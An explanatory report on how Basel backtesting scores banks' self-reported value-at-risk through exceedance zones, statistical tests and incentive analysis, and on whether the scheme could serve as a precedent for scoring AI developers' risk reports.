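# Basel backtesting of banks' own risk models as a precedent for scoring AI developers' risk reports

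## Banks' own risk figures and the question they raise for AI

Basel backtesting checks banks' estimates of their own trading risk. Each day a bank estimates how much it could lose on its trading positions, and its supervisor (the public authority that oversees it) uses that estimate to set part of the capital the bank must have. The bank later compares the estimates with the profits and losses that followed. If losses were larger than the estimate on too many days, the capital requirement can go up. The rules come from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a body of central bankers and bank supervisors that the central-bank governors of the Group of Ten countries founded in 1975. According to the committee's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to Incorporate Market Risks* (1996), national supervisors had until the end of 1997 to bring the rules into force.

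Under this scheme, a regulator accepts a firm's own estimate of its risk, uses it to set how much capital the firm must hold, and then scores it against what actually happens. Companies that build the most capable AI systems also report on the risks of their own products, so the scheme could be a precedent for scoring those reports. How good a precedent it is depends on details of banking that need explaining first.

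### Bank capital

A bank pays for its loans and securities partly with borrowed money, such as deposits and bonds, and partly with its own funds, called capital. Capital consists mainly of money that shareholders paid in and profits that the bank kept, and it equals what the bank owns minus what it owes.

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that it does not have to repay, which lets it absorb losses. A bank with assets of $100 billion and debts of $95 billion has capital of $5 billion. If it loses $3 billion on bad loans, its capital shrinks to $2 billion and it can still repay everyone it owes. If it loses $6 billion, it owes more than it owns and is insolvent.

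A capital requirement limits how much of its business a bank may fund with debt. Capital is a way of funding assets and not an asset itself, so Farag, Harland and Nixon warn in *Bank capital and liquidity*, a 2013 Bank of England primer, that it is misleading to say banks "hold" capital or "set it aside". Admati (2024), a finance professor at Stanford writing to US regulators, objects more strongly that this wording makes capital sound like idle cash, which lets bank lobbyists claim that capital rules take money out of the economy.

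Banks generally want that limit to be looser. One reason is that governments tend to rescue banks. Farag and colleagues explain that lenders who expect a rescue don't charge a bank properly for the risks it takes, so debt is cheap and the bank uses more of it than is good for everyone else. Admati describes this as a transfer, because debt lets a bank shift risk and cost onto others and collect subsidies that equity funding would not bring. Bankers reply that equity is expensive and that lending suffers when they need more of it. Admati thinks this confuses a cost to the bank with a cost to society. The dispute matters less for risk reporting, because on both accounts the bank itself wants less capital.

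Regulators also tie the capital requirement to risk. "The greater the risks, the more required," as the Bank of England's *What is capital?* puts it. A lower measure of risk is therefore worth money to a bank, sometimes a great deal. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* reported that the average risk weight for British banks as a group, the percentage by which regulators scale assets for riskiness, had fallen by 7½ percentage points since the start of 2016. As a result, the same benchmark ratio corresponded to about £60 billion less capital. The Bank attributed the fall to changes in what banks own and how risky it is, so the fall is not evidence that any bank understated its risk. The figure does give an idea of how much capital can depend on measured risk, though it covers far more than trading.

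### The trading book and self-reported risk

Regulators divide a bank's positions into two books. The Basel Committee's *Boundary between the banking book and the trading book* defines the trading book as positions in financial instruments and commodities that the bank takes on "with trading intent" or to hedge other positions in the same book. Hedging means taking a second position that should gain when the first loses. The banking book contains the rest, such as mortgages and business loans that the bank means to keep.

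Losses appear at very different speeds in the two books. A bank normally records a loan at its original cost, less repayments and provisions, and may not write it off until some time after the borrower defaults. The bank values its trading book at current market prices, so if the price of a bond drops, the book shows the loss the same day. Regulators call the danger of such losses market risk and set a separate capital requirement for it.

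A supervisor cannot easily measure a big bank's market risk on a given evening. *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014), a study of five large US banks, reports that a bank's risk estimate can cover several thousand separate exposures to interest rates, currencies, share prices and the like, with positions that change daily. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) concludes that outsiders depend on the bank's own information to judge how risky it is. The paper refers to self-reported risk, which in this report means a figure that a firm produces for its own risk and that its regulator uses to decide how to treat it. That use creates a problem because it gives the firm a stake in the figure it reports.

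A regulator can avoid the trouble by using a standardised approach, which is a capital formula that the regulator sets. The alternative is an internal model, the bank's own risk model, which its supervisor approves for setting capital. A formula leaves the bank less room for judgement, but it can badly misstate the risk of a complicated portfolio. An internal model can reflect the portfolio's risk much more closely, but it depends on assumptions that the bank picks, such as how much prices vary and how far they move together. Begley and colleagues point out that these assumptions can change the result significantly.

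### Value-at-risk

Banks report value-at-risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a stated share of days. The Basel rules set that share at 1 day in 100, which is called a 99% VaR. Large banks began using VaR in the early 1990s to manage their own trading, before any capital rule referred to it.

Suppose that on Monday evening a bank reports a one-day 99% VaR of $10 million. It is claiming a 1% chance of losing more than $10 million on Tuesday with the positions it holds at the close of business. Tuesday's result can't settle whether the claim was right, but the bank makes a new claim every trading day, about 250 times a year. If the claims are accurate, losses should exceed the reported figure on an average of 250 × 0.01 = 2.5 days a year. This holds even if the figure changes daily, since each day's loss is compared only with the figure for that day.

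A day when the loss exceeds the reported VaR is an exceedance (called an "exception" in Basel texts). Coverage is the share of days without an exceedance, and the target is 99%. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory Framework for the Use of "Backtesting"* (1996) gives the example of 200 days, in which two exceedances are expected. Twelve exceedances in a year would be strong evidence that the bank's figures were too low, and none in three years would suggest that they were too high.

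The bank in the example has made no claim about how much it will lose on the two or three bad days, so its VaR is not a worst case, though it is easy to mistake for one. A loss of $11 million would count as one exceedance, and so would a loss of $300 million.

Banks calculate VaR in several ways. Historical simulation was the most common method among the five banks that O'Brien and Szerszen studied. The bank works out what tonight's positions would have gained or lost under the price changes of each past day in some window, say the last 500 days. The 99% VaR is the loss that only five of those 500 hypothetical results exceed. Another method estimates how much each price varies and how prices move together, and combines these estimates into a standard deviation for the whole portfolio. If gains and losses follow the normal distribution (the bell curve), the 99% VaR is 2.33 standard deviations,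 so a VaR of $10 million corresponds to a standard deviation of about $4.3 million.

Both methods use past prices, and someone has to choose how far back the data goes. A calm period gives a low VaR, so the figure can fall even if the portfolio stays the same.

### From the figure to a capital requirement

A one-day loss is a poor guide to how much capital a bank needs, because in a crisis the bank may be unable to sell. The Basel rules therefore ask for the loss over ten trading days with positions unchanged. Banks could get there by multiplying the one-day figure by the square root of ten, about 3.16. (The square root is right if each day's price change is independent of the others and equally variable. Options, whose value can change out of proportion to the underlying price, fit the shortcut badly.)

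The requirement is then the higher of two amounts:

- the previous day's ten-day VaR
- the average ten-day VaR over the last 60 business days, multiplied by at least 3

If the bank in the example has reported $10 million every day for 60 days, its ten-day VaR is $31.6 million and three times that is about $95 million. The bank must hold the larger amount, which is the second unless yesterday's VaR is more than three times the recent average. If the bank had reported $8 million on the same positions, it would need about $76 million of capital. That is $19 million less, or roughly $9.5 million for each $1 million cut from the daily figure.

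In 1996 the Basel Committee gave two kinds of reason for multiplying banks' risk figures by three. Losses can pile up over a long bad stretch, which a ten-day figure doesn't cover. Models also have weaknesses: extreme price moves are more frequent than the normal distribution implies, volatility can change abruptly, and end-of-day positions leave out trading during the day. Many banks thought the factor too high, and some said their models were precise enough to need none. American Banker's *Basel Committee to Grapple With Market Risk at Meeting* described the factor more bluntly than the Committee did, as compensation for the low estimates regulators expected from individual banks.

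The factor makes sense as a defence against honest error. It does less against deliberate understatement, because cautious and careless banks both multiply by three, and the factor triples the capital a bank saves by understating its risk. To treat these banks differently, the Committee needed to look at results, so it made the multiplier rise with the number of exceedances.

### How the 1996 amendment came about

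The Basel Committee's first Capital Accord, in 1988, set capital standards without a charge for market risk. In April 1993 the Committee proposed to add one, calculated with a fixed formula rather than from banks' own figures. The Committee's *An Internal Model-Based Approach to Market Risk Capital Requirements* (1995) lists the banks' objections. The formula took too little account of how positions in different markets offset each other, so it didn't reward a bank enough for spreading its risks. It didn't fit the systems that banks already ran, and it gave them no good reason to improve those systems, because better measurement would not change the requirement. Susan Krause, a senior US bank regulator, told reporters that bankers had called the plan "too crude" and said that it overstated their risk.

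During 1994 the Committee looked into using banks' internal models instead. It drew up a test portfolio of about 350 positions and asked fifteen banks in the major countries to calculate the portfolio's ten-day 99% VaR as of the same date. The raw results varied considerably, partly because of confusion in entering the positions and differences in how banks treated options. After the Committee allowed for this, slightly over half of the results were reasonably close together, but significant differences remained among the rest. One cause was the length of the price history banks used, which ranged from a few months to several years.

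The Basel Committee called the results of its study "sufficiently reassuring" to go ahead, which seems a little generous. The exercise showed that most of the disagreement had causes that a rule could address, and the Committee later required at least a year of price history. But the banks' answers did not affect how much capital they had to hold, so the spread reflected honest differences in method. The exercise could not show what banks would do with the same freedom once a lower number saved them money.

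In April 1995 the Committee published a proposal with both options, a standardised approach and internal models. American Banker's *Basel Committee Drops Formula Approach to Weighing Market Risk* reported that the Committee was "bowing to pressure from major banks". That seems partly right, although the complaints about the formula also had merit. The final amendment of January 1996 kept the factor of three but gave the banks more of what they had asked for. It let them assume that risks in, say, shares and currencies would partly offset each other, whereas the 1995 draft had made them add the two risks together.

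The largest US banks preferred the "precommitment approach", which the Federal Reserve had suggested in the summer of 1995. Under this approach, a bank would decide how much capital to set against its trading and would face a penalty if its losses exceeded that amount. The Basel Committee did not adopt it. Even so, Krause called the use of banks' own models "new territory for us in capital regulation" and thought regulators should consider it for other kinds of risk.

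### The parallel with AI developers

An AI developer is in much the same position with its regulator as a bank with a large trading book. It knows more about the danger than the regulator does, because it trains the system, tests it before outsiders can, and sees failures that outsiders may never hear about. It also gains from reporting low risk, since a product that looks safe can go on sale sooner and with fewer costly safeguards. A regulator could ask the developer for a number, such as the probability that a given system will cause a catastrophe of a stated size within a year, and then attach consequences to it, as the Basel Committee tied capital requirements to VaR.

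A bank's trading book produces a result every working day, so after a year the supervisor has about 250 results to compare with the bank's claims. AI catastrophes provide no such regular results. If a developer reports a 1% chance of catastrophe in the coming year, the regulator should expect a year without one, but that would also happen 95 times in 100 if the true chance were 5%. Perhaps a regulator could score developers on more frequent events, but it would still have to show that those events are informative about catastrophe. Because banks have daily results, their record is a good place to see how well such scoring can work at all.

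## How the 1996 exceedance test works

Every quarter the bank counts its exceedances of the one-day 99% VaR over the latest twelve months, roughly 250 trading days. The supervisor uses the count to decide whether the bank's multiplier stays at 3 or rises to as much as 4. The Basel Committee wanted the first formal count by the end of 1998, a year after the deadline for the capital rules. Because each count covers a full year, a bad week is included in about four of them.

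The capital requirement uses a ten-day VaR, but the backtest uses a one-day figure. *Bank Capital Requirements for Market Risk* (Hendricks and Hirtle, 1997) explains that a year contains only about 26 separate ten-day periods. An accurate ten-day VaR would produce an exceedance about once in four years, so a supervisor would need many years to judge a model. The Committee added that big trading banks change their positions a great deal within ten days, so the ten-day result is a poor check on a VaR calculated for the starting positions. Testing one-day figures avoids both problems but leaves the step from one day to ten untested.

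### Actual and hypothetical results

A bank calculates VaR as if its positions will not change after the close of business. Its actual profit or loss for the next day also includes the results of that day's trading and the fees its customers pay, neither of which VaR covers.

Suppose the VaR is $10 million. Overnight positions lose $11 million, but the trading desk earns $2 million in fees, so the day's actual loss is $9 million and there is no exceedance, even though the positions lost more than the VaR. If overnight positions instead lose $7 million and traders lose another $5 million on deals made during the day, the actual loss of $12 million is an exceedance, although the VaR was adequate for the positions it covered.

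The alternative is a hypothetical result, which is the profit or loss the bank would have made if it had left its end-of-day positions unchanged. The Committee considered this the cleaner test of whether a bank calculates its VaR correctly. It still found actual results useful because they can show that a correctly calculated VaR misses much of the bank's real volatility. For example, a desk that trades heavily all day and closes most of its positions by evening would have a tiny VaR but large daily swings in profit and loss. The Committee urged banks to develop the ability to run both tests, and it let national supervisors choose which to emphasise.

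US regulators let banks use the actual results they already had. Hendricks and Hirtle explain that hypothetical results could be burdensome to calculate, and that actual results didn't bias the test in a clear direction, since fees reduce the number of exceedances and trading during the day tends to increase it. This argument is reasonable for banks as a group but less convincing for a bank with large, steady fee income and little trading during the day, which gets an easier test than its competitors. As a crude remedy, the Committee mentions subtracting the average daily result from every day's result before counting exceedances.

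### Deriving the zones

The supervisor doesn't need to look inside a bank's model to know how many exceedances an accurate one should produce. If the VaR is accurate, each day has a 1% chance of an exceedance. If in addition each day's outcome is independent of the others, the number of exceedances in 250 days follows the binomial distribution, the same one that gives the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. The chance of exactly x exceedances is

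C(250, x) × 0.01ˣ × 0.99²⁵⁰⁻ˣ

where C(250, x) is the number of ways to pick x days out of 250. The chance of none at all is 0.99²⁵⁰, or 8.1%. The chance of exactly one is 250 × 0.01 × 0.99²⁴⁹, or 20.5%. Adding these up gives the cumulative probability, the chance of that number or fewer.

The yellow zone begins at the first number of exceedances whose cumulative probability reaches 95%. Four or fewer exceedances have a probability of 89.22% and five or fewer have 95.88%, so yellow begins at five. The red zone begins at ten, where the cumulative probability reaches 99.99%. The Committee told supervisors to repeat the calculation with the same two percentages for samples of a different size.

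A bank with an accurate model has four or fewer exceedances in 89.22% of years, so it has a 10.8% chance of five or more, which puts it in the yellow zone or worse. That is more than twice the 5% that the 95.88% figure might suggest, because that figure includes years with exactly five exceedances, which already count as yellow. Had the Committee started the zone at six, the chance would have been 4.1%. Hendricks and Hirtle counted seventeen US commercial banks with enough trading activity at the end of 1996 to come under the rules. If all seventeen had perfect models, we would still expect about two of them to have five or more exceedances at any given count. A bank with an accurate model reaches the red zone, which starts at ten exceedances, in only about 0.03% of years.

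### The additions to the multiplier

| Zone | Exceedances in 250 days | Addition | Multiplier | Chance of this many or fewer if the VaR is accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 | 0.00 | 3.00 | 8.11% |
| Green | 1 | 0.00 | 3.00 | 28.58% |
| Green | 2 | 0.00 | 3.00 | 54.32% |
| Green | 3 | 0.00 | 3.00 | 75.81% |
| Green | 4 | 0.00 | 3.00 | 89.22% |
| Yellow | 5 | 0.40 | 3.40 | 95.88% |
| Yellow | 6 | 0.50 | 3.50 | 98.63% |
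| Yellow | 7 | 0.65 | 3.65 | 99.60% |
| Yellow | 8 | 0.75 | 3.75 | 99.89% |
| Yellow | 9 | 0.85 | 3.85 | 99.97% |
| Red | 10 or more | 1.00 | 4.00 | 99.99% (for exactly 10) |

These numbers lasted. The same additions appear in the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *MAR99 Application guidance* (2019), a chapter of its consolidated rulebook.

The Committee meant each addition to the multiplier to bring a bank's figure back to 99% coverage. Five exceedances in 250 days suggest that the VaR covers only 98% of days. If profits and losses follow the normal distribution, a 98% VaR is about 2.05 standard deviations and a 99% VaR is 2.33, which is about 1.14 times as much. Raising a multiplier of 3 by the same proportion means adding roughly 0.40.

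Repeating the calculation for six to ten exceedances gives 0.53, 0.65, 0.77, 0.88 and 0.99, which are close to the additions in the table. The Committee wrote that it also had "fat tails" in mind when it chose the additions, since the extreme results that the normal distribution understates may call for larger ones. This is hard to see in the table, where no addition is more than about 0.01 above what the normal distribution gives and several are slightly below it.

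A bank that reports a VaR of $10 million every day needs about $95 million of capital. A fifth exceedance raises the requirement to about $107 million, and a tenth raises it to about $126 million. Further exceedances don't raise it any more. Whether amounts like these discourage a bank from understating its risk also depends on how much it saves by doing so.

### How often the test is wrong

A supervisor using this test can mistakenly penalise a bank whose VaR is accurate or pass a bank whose VaR is too low. The Committee published the binomial probabilities for both mistakes, giving the chance that a bank falls in each zone at various levels of true coverage. The third column is the shortfall in the reported VaR if results follow the normal distribution.

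| True coverage | Average exceedances a year | VaR too low by | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.5 | 0% | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 5 | 12% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 7.5 | 19% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 96% | 10 | 25% | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
| 95% | 12.5 | 29% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

Under a normal distribution, a 97% VaR is 1.88 standard deviations and a 99% VaR is 2.33, so a bank whose 99% VaR covers only 97% of days reports a figure about a fifth too low, and its capital is too low by the same proportion. The bank that reports $8 million when the accurate figure is $10 million has almost exactly this coverage, and about one chance in eight of staying in the green zone for the year. The shortfall is larger when the distribution has fatter tails. Campbell (2005), in *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures*, calculates a shortfall of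 27% for a t-distribution with five degrees of freedom, a bell-shaped curve that gives extreme results more weight than a normal distribution does.

The Committee claimed that accepting green results leads to "only a small chance of erroneously accepting an inaccurate model". Its own probabilities support this for coverage of 95% or 96%, and perhaps 97% if 12.8% counts as small, but not for 98%. A bank with 98% coverage has twice as many exceedances as it should, yet it stays green in 43.9% of years. If half of all banks had accurate models and the other half had 98% coverage, about a third of the green results would come from the inaccurate half.

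Moving the boundary would not have helped much. If the yellow zone began at three exceedances, a bank with 98% coverage would go unflagged only 12.2% of the time, but 45.7% of banks with accurate models would be flagged. If it began at seven, only 1.4% of banks with accurate models would be flagged, but a bank with 97% coverage would go unflagged 37.5% of the time. The Committee acknowledged that no single cut-off keeps both kinds of error low, and gave this as its reason for having three zones. It thought a clear but imperfect rule was better than leaving everything to a supervisor's judgement or having no incentive.

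Several green years in a row are decent evidence that a bank's model is accurate, though one is not. A bank with 98% coverage has a 43.9% chance of staying green in one year but only about an 8% chance of doing so in three separate years running. But false alarms accumulate too: over five separate years, an accurate bank has about a 43% chance of ending at least one outside the green zone, and the quarterly counts in between give it more chances to leave the zone by bad luck.

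More data would reduce both errors. Campbell, citing earlier work by Federal Reserve economist Paul Kupiec, reports that a standard statistical test on one year of data has about a 65% chance of catching a bank that reports a 97% VaR as a 99% VaR. With two years of data, the chance is about 90%. But a supervisor who waits for two years of data takes longer to notice that a bank's model has stopped working.

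### What the supervisor may decide

Because about one accurate bank in nine has five or more exceedances in a year, an automatic penalty in the yellow zone would often punish banks for bad luck. The Committee said it had no interest in doing that, so it made the penalty a presumption. The multiplier goes up unless the bank can show that an increase is not warranted, which puts the burden of proof on the bank rather than the supervisor.

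A bank can offer several kinds of evidence. It can run the same test separately for each trading unit, which may trace the exceedances to one desk or one part of the model. It can test its VaR at other percentiles, where there are more exceedances to count. The Committee also expected banks to document and explain every exceedance. It sorted the possible explanations into four classes and said how supervisors should respond to each:

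- **Basic integrity of the model.** The bank's systems leave out some of the risk, for instance because an overseas office reports its positions incorrectly, or the bank has calculated volatilities or correlations wrongly. The addition should apply, and the model may need a substantial review.
- **Insufficient precision.** The model is too coarse for some instruments. It may, for instance, group bonds into too few bands of maturity. Every model has some of this, so the supervisor should impose the addition if the bank's model seems more prone to it than other banks' models.
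- **Bad luck or unexpected markets.** The day was simply one of the 1 in 100, or prices moved more than the past suggested, or they moved together in an unusual way. The Committee expected this from any VaR model at least some of the time.
- **Trading during the day.** The bank changed its positions and lost money after it had calculated the VaR. This needn't reflect on the model, but the supervisor should still consider the addition.

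Supervisors could also consider how far each loss exceeded the VaR and how well the bank met the general standards for risk management. The Committee generally thought a higher multiplier was appropriate for a problem the bank could correct, but not for a sudden burst of volatility that nearly every model would miss. If a model had severe problems with its basic integrity, the supervisor should consider withdrawing permission to use it.

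The third class seems to be the weak point. A bank that calibrates its model to an unusually calm period will have too many exceedances. It can truthfully describe them as unexpected market moves, because prices did move more than the model predicted, even though its own choice of data made them unexpected. Since bad luck and an overly optimistic model produce the same kind of day, a supervisor can tell them apart only by looking at the model or at how other banks did on the same dates.

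The Committee gave supervisors much less discretion in the red zone. Ten or more exceedances lead to an automatic presumption that the model is faulty. The supervisor should raise the multiplier from 3 to 4, investigate, and require the bank to start improving the model immediately.

Even in the red zone, the Committee allowed an exception for what it called a major regime shift, in which volatilities and correlations across markets change abruptly. A bank that did not update its estimates at once could have many exceedances within a few weeks, all for the same reason. The supervisor might then require only that the bank update its model as quickly as it soundly can. The Committee wanted this only in the most extraordinary circumstances, and in the same passage committed itself to an "automatic and non-discretionary" increase in the capital requirement for red-zone results. These two positions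 are difficult to reconcile. A regime shift is likely to affect many banks together, so supervisors would have to decide whether to apply the exception across an industry under stress.

There is a statistical argument for the exception. The binomial calculation assumes that exceedances are independent, so that one on Monday doesn't make another on Tuesday more likely. Ten exceedances from a single market shock break this assumption, so they are weaker evidence about the bank's usual coverage than ten spread over the year. They may still be evidence of another fault that counting exceedances can't detect.

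### Testing coverage and clustering

An accurate VaR rises when markets become riskier, so exceedances stay equally rare in calm and turbulent periods and don't cluster. Berkowitz, Christoffersen and Pelletier (2009), in *Evaluating Value-at-Risk Models with Desk-Level Data*, state more generally that nothing the bank knew when it calculated the VaR should help predict an exceedance. If something did help, the bank should have used it to calculate a better VaR.

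Statisticians have separate tests for the number of exceedances and for their timing. The standard test of the number comes from Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*. It compares how well two rates explain the bank's record: the rate that the bank actually had, p = x/250, and the required rate of 1%. The statistic is

2 × [x × ln(p/0.01) + (250 − x) × ln((1 − p)/0.99)]

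where ln is the natural logarithm. It is zero if p is exactly 1%, and it grows as p moves away in either direction. By the usual convention a statistician rejects the VaR if the result is above 3.84, a level that accurate forecasts would exceed 5% of the time in a large sample.

A bank with four exceedances in a year, all on consecutive days, has an exceedance rate of 4/250, or 1.6%. The statistic is 2 × (1.880 − 1.495), or 0.77, so the bank passes easily. It would fail at seven exceedances, where the statistic is 5.50. The yellow zone therefore begins two exceedances before this test would reject the VaR. Unlike the Basel rule, the test can also reject a VaR for being too high, as it does when there are no exceedances and the statistic is 5.03.

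That makes the convention misleading for a single year of data, since a bank with an accurate model has no exceedances in 8.1% of years. In the 1999 Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco article *Methods for Evaluating Value-at-Risk Estimates*, Lopez ran 10,000 simulations of 250 days and found a false-alarm rate of 9.5%, nearly twice the nominal 5%.

Kupiec's test ignores the dates of the four exceedances. Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating Interval Forecasts*, criticised most earlier work for checking only the average rate. His test for clustering groups days by whether the day before had an exceedance. The bank in the example has 249 pairs of consecutive days. An exceedance followed 1 of the 245 days without one and 3 of the 4 days with one. If exceedances were independent, these two rates would be about the same.

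The test compares how well two separate rates explain the record with how well one common rate of 4 in 249 does. The logarithm of the probability of the record is −8.75 with separate rates and −20.49 with a common rate. Twice the difference is about 23.5, and the usual cut-off is again 3.84, so the VaR fails by a wide margin. (A joint test adds the two statistics, which gives about 24.3 against a cut-off of 5.99.)

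Under the Basel rule this bank is in the green zone, so its capital multiplier does not rise. Campbell uses much the same case to criticise the rule. He argues that four such losses in a row may be a stronger sign of poor risk management than eight spread evenly over time, and may also be harder for a bank to survive. Yet eight in a year would raise the multiplier, while four would not. His view is nearly the reverse of the Committee's allowance for regime shifts, which treats a cluster as a possible excuse. The two views are compatible up to a point, because a cluster is better evidence of how slowly the bank's model reacts than of its average coverage.

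Christoffersen's test compares each day only with the day before, so it would miss exceedances that tend to recur a week apart. A later test by Christoffersen and Pelletier uses the number of days between exceedances instead. In one comparison that Campbell cites, the later test detected an inaccurate VaR 46% of the time, against 28% for the original. Testing the number and timing of exceedances jointly doesn't always help, because a joint test is less likely to detect a VaR that fails on only one of them.

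All of these tests often miss wrong models when they use only a single year of data. Lopez simulated 250 days of returns a thousand times and checked how often the tests rejected models he knew were wrong. In most of the cases he examined, the tests rejected the wrong model less than 75% of the time, and often less than half the time. When a model understated the variance of returns by a quarter, which makes the VaR about 13% too low, Kupiec's test rejected it in 30.4% of runs and the joint test in 32.9%. When volatility changed from day to day and the bank used historical simulation, the figures were 23.2% and 33.1%. The second result is more worrying because many large banks use historical simulation, and the joint test is designed partly to detect the clusters of exceedances that such a slow-moving model produces.

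Berkowitz and colleagues compared a wider set of tests in simulations based on the trading results of four business lines at one large bank. A test by Robert Engle and Simone Manganelli performed best overall. It checks whether earlier exceedances and the latest VaR help to predict the next exceedance. This test uses more of the information in the same year of data, but like the others it relies on only a handful of exceedances.

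Lopez proposed to score each exceedance as 1 plus the square of the excess loss, so that larger misses count for more. He cites a study in which losses exceeded the VaR by 30 to 40% on average, and by up to 300% in extreme cases. In his simulations, this score separated accurate from inaccurate models better than counting exceedances did. When he compared an accurate model with one that understated the variance by a quarter, the accurate model scored better in 99.7% of runs, against 94.4% when he only counted exceedances. However, a supervisor has no accurate model to compare with. To decide whether a bank's score is too high, the supervisor must assume how the bank's returns are distributed, which counting exceedances does not require.

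## Whether the penalty makes honest reporting pay

A bank tempted to understate its VaR will weigh the capital it would save against the penalty it might pay if losses expose the low figure. Economists call a rule incentive compatible if everyone it covers does best by telling the truth. For a risk report, this means the capital a bank saves by understating its risk must not exceed the resulting increase in its expected penalty (the penalty times the chance of paying it).

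### A condition for honest reports

Sizova (2022), in *Banks' Next Top Model*, writes this down for a bank that makes a single investment of size 1. The investment fails with probability ω, which the bank knows and the regulator doesn't. The bank reports a probability ω′, which may be different. If the bank is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about average results, its payoff is

1 − K(ω′) − ωT(ω′)

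K(ω′) is the capital that the regulator requires when the bank reports risk ω′. The bank can fund the remaining share of the investment, 1 − K(ω′), with deposits, which it prefers to capital. T(ω′) is the penalty, which the bank pays only if the investment fails. The bank's report affects both K and T, but the chance of paying the penalty is the true risk, ω, whatever the bank reports.

The bank has no reason to move its report slightly away from the truth if

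K′(ω) = −ωT′(ω)

K′(ω) is the rate at which required capital rises with reported risk, so it measures the capital a bank saves by reporting a little less. T′(ω), the rate at which the penalty changes with the report, has to be negative, and −ωT′(ω) is the rise in the expected penalty when the bank reports a little less. The condition therefore requires the heaviest penalties for banks that report the least risk, because they save the most capital if the report is false.

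In one of Sizova's numerical examples, a bank with a true ω of 0.33 needs capital of 0.71 and faces a penalty of 0.65. (The numbers are only illustrative, since no real bank funds 71% of its assets with capital.) If the bank reports 0.25 instead, it needs capital of 0.62 but faces a penalty of 0.97. This saves 0.09 in capital but raises the expected penalty by 0.33 × 0.32, or about 0.11, so the bank does slightly better by reporting honestly.

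The Basel penalty is the bank's reported VaR multiplied by an add-on that rises with the number of exceedances. In the red zone the add-on is 1, so a bank that accurately reports a ten-day VaR of $31.6 million needs another $31.6 million of capital. A bank with the same risk that reports half as much needs only another $15.8 million there. But under-reporting also makes exceedances more likely, and a calculation is needed to show which effect is larger.

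### The 1996 penalties in numbers

Suppose a bank understates its VaR by the same proportion every day and its daily results are independent and normally distributed. Suppose also the supervisor applies every addition to the capital multiplier automatically and never withdraws the model. The Basel Committee's binomial probabilities then give the average addition for each level of coverage.

With 97% coverage, the chances of five, six, seven, eight and nine exceedances are 10.9%, 13.8%, 14.9%, 14.0% and 11.6%, and the chance of ten or more is 22.1%. The average addition to the multiplier, weighted by these chances, is 0.63, so the average multiplier is 3.63. Since the bank reports only 81% of its true VaR, it needs capital equal to 3.63 × 0.81 = 2.94 times its true VaR. The table shows the same calculation for other banks, with capital as a multiple of the true ten-day VaR.

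| True coverage | Reported share of true VaR | Capital at a multiplier of 3 | Average penalty | Total capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (honest) | 100% | 3.00 | 0.05 | 3.05 |
| 98% | 88% | 2.65 | 0.28 | 2.93 |
| 97% | 81% | 2.43 | 0.51 | 2.94 |
| 96% | 75% | 2.26 | 0.63 | 2.89 |
| 95% | 71% | 2.12 | 0.67 | 2.79 |
| 87.8% | 50% | 1.50 | 0.50 | 2.00 |

The honest bank needs the most capital. If the true one-day VaR is $10 million, the bank with 97% coverage lowers its capital requirement by about $18 million before penalties, and the higher multiplier adds back about $15 million. The multiplier therefore offsets most of the gain from a moderate understatement, but a much smaller share of the gain from a gross one. A bank that reports half its true VaR has about 30 exceedances a year and always receives the maximum addition to its multiplier, yet it needs about a third less capital than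 the honest bank.

The additions to a bank's capital multiplier do not, on their own, give it a financial reason to report honestly. The Basel Committee set them only to restore 99% coverage, so they correct a capital shortfall more than they punish it. A bank that understates its risk and then has the shortfall fully corrected is no worse off than if it had been honest. A bank with 98% coverage gets no addition at all in the 43.9% of years when it stays in the green zone.

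The cap on the multiplier further weakens the incentive to report honestly. A bank that reports less than three-quarters of its true VaR needs less capital, even at the maximum multiplier of four, than if it reported the true VaR at the minimum of three. Below roughly 95% coverage, the average penalty in dollars falls as the bank reports a lower VaR, because the addition to the multiplier is already near its limit and applies to a smaller figure.

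The rule discourages a bank from overstating its risk. A VaR that covered 99.5% of days would require capital of about 3.33 times the true VaR.

Most of the assumptions in this calculation flatter the rule:

- **Normal results.** With fatter tails, the same coverage goes with a larger understatement. Using the 27% shortfall that Campbell calculated for a t-distribution, a bank with 97% coverage would need only about 2.65 times its true VaR.
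- **Independent days.** Exceedances that come in clusters often fall in a year when the bank has already had ten, and the eleventh costs nothing.
- **Automatic additions.** Supervisors may waive additions in the yellow zone. If they always did, the gain from 98% coverage would rise from 0.12 to about 0.33 times the true VaR.
- **A constant understatement.** A real bank knows its own count. It can report less after a clean few months and more when it gets close to five exceedances, so it can do at least as well as a bank that never adjusts.

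Assuming that supervisors never withdraw a model has the opposite effect, and so does assuming that a bank cares only about capital. Exceedances can lead to an investigation, awkward questions from investors and, eventually, the loss of permission to use the model. If anything under the 1996 rules makes honest reporting worthwhile for a bank, it is these consequences.

Suppose that landing in the red zone had a further cost equivalent, for the bank, to holding extra capital. To cancel the gain from 97% coverage, that cost would need to be about half the bank's true VaR. For 98% coverage, it would need to be about 3.9 times the true VaR, which is more than the whole capital requirement. It would have to be this large because a bank with 98% coverage reaches the red zone in only 3% of years. The threat of withdrawal may therefore deter large lies but does little to deter small ones.

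Scrutiny that begins in the yellow zone is more promising. If any result outside green cost the bank about 0.3 times its true VaR, honest reporting would be the cheapest option in the table down to 95% coverage. However, honest banks would also bear that cost in 10.8% of years.

### Other models of the bank's choice

Lucas (2001), in *Evaluating the Basle Guidelines for Backtesting Banks' Internal Risk Management Models*, reached much the same conclusion with a fuller model. Holding capital has an opportunity cost in this model, and the bank picks the risk model that serves it best under a simplified version of the Basel rules. He found that banks are prone to under-report risk and that only a much stricter penalty scheme would align their incentives with the supervisor's. An earlier version, *Testing backtesting* (Lucas 1998), varied how far ahead the bank plans and how fat the tails are,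 and the result generally held. *Evaluation of the Basel VaR-based market risk charge*, a later analysis of the Basel II rules, also argues that the penalty factor gives too weak an incentive.

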